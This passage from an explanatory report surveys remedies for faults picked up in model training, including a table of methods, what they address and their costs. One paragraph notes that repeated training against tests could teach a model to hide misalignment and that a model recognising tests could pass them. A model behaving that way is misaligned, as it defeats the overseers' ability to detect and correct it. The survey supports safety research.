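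The researchers made the model state more truths by changing its internal activity, so their results don't show that every remedy for hallucination weakens refusals. Rewarding a model for abstaining, by contrast, teaches it to decline more often. A developer who uses such a reward would still need to test the model separately on harmful requests, because declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety may depend on different features.

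### Checks after training

No remedy is reliable enough to replace testing the trained model. If a fault appears, a small amount of further training may remove it, as training on secure code did for GPT-4o.

Rare faults take a lot of testing to find. If a model shows a fault in 1 of every 1,000 answers, a tester needs about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Some faults also appear only in long conversations. Chen and colleagues audited the models trained on cleaned data and saw a reduction in concerning behaviour only in their longest audits, which ran for 30 turns.

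Developers who repeatedly train away whatever their tests find may also overfit to those tests. Chen and colleagues warn that this could even teach a model to hide its misalignment. Keeping some tests out of this training would help detect overfitting, but a model that can tell when it is being tested could pass those too.

### Matching remedies to causes

A remedy is unlikely to help if it addresses the wrong cause. Removing false statements from the training data, for example, won't stop a model from forgetting old facts as it learns new ones.

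| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | Largest test described | Main cost or failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast-guided cleaning | Learning from bad examples | GPT-4.1 | Unclear benefit in conversation |
| Answers from a different teacher | Traits inherited from model-written data | Gemini | The new teacher may have faults too |
| Safe examples in the mixture | Too few examples of good behaviour | GPT-4o | A cue can bring the fault back |
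| KL penalty in SFT | Spread to unrelated requests | 70 billion parameters | Wanted traits spread less too |
| Self-distillation; known facts last | Interference with old facts | Small open models | Extra training or data |
| Reward for abstaining | Rewards that favour guessing | Beam, 501 billion parameters | Too many refusals if set badly |
| Inoculation prompting | Learning a bad persona from flawed answers | Anthropic's production RL | Similar prompts bring the fault back |
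| Preventative steering | The same, even for some traits a prompt can't produce | 70 billion parameters | Needs a suitable vector and strength |
| Inoculation adapters | The same | 70 billion parameters | Extra training; less of the wanted trait |
| RL on good traits | Bad strategies and personas that RL may reinforce | An OpenAI model | More refusals; weak results on some open models |
| Protecting refusal features | Overlap between hallucination and refusal | 8 billion parameters | Needs a trained autoencoder |
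| Removing a faulty reward | Spread of a rewarded habit | ChatGPT | The developer must find the reward first |
| Restarting from the original model | Growth over repeated training | 70 billion parameters | Discards what earlier rounds taught |

Self-distillation, reintroducing facts and protecting refusal features have the weakest evidence for larger models, because researchers tested them mainly on models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. Tests of preventative steering, inoculation adapters and KL penalties in SFT reached 70 billion parameters, still far fewer than Beam has. RL on good traits has worked on one of OpenAI's own models, but the only clear success outside the company is on a model with 20 billion parameters.
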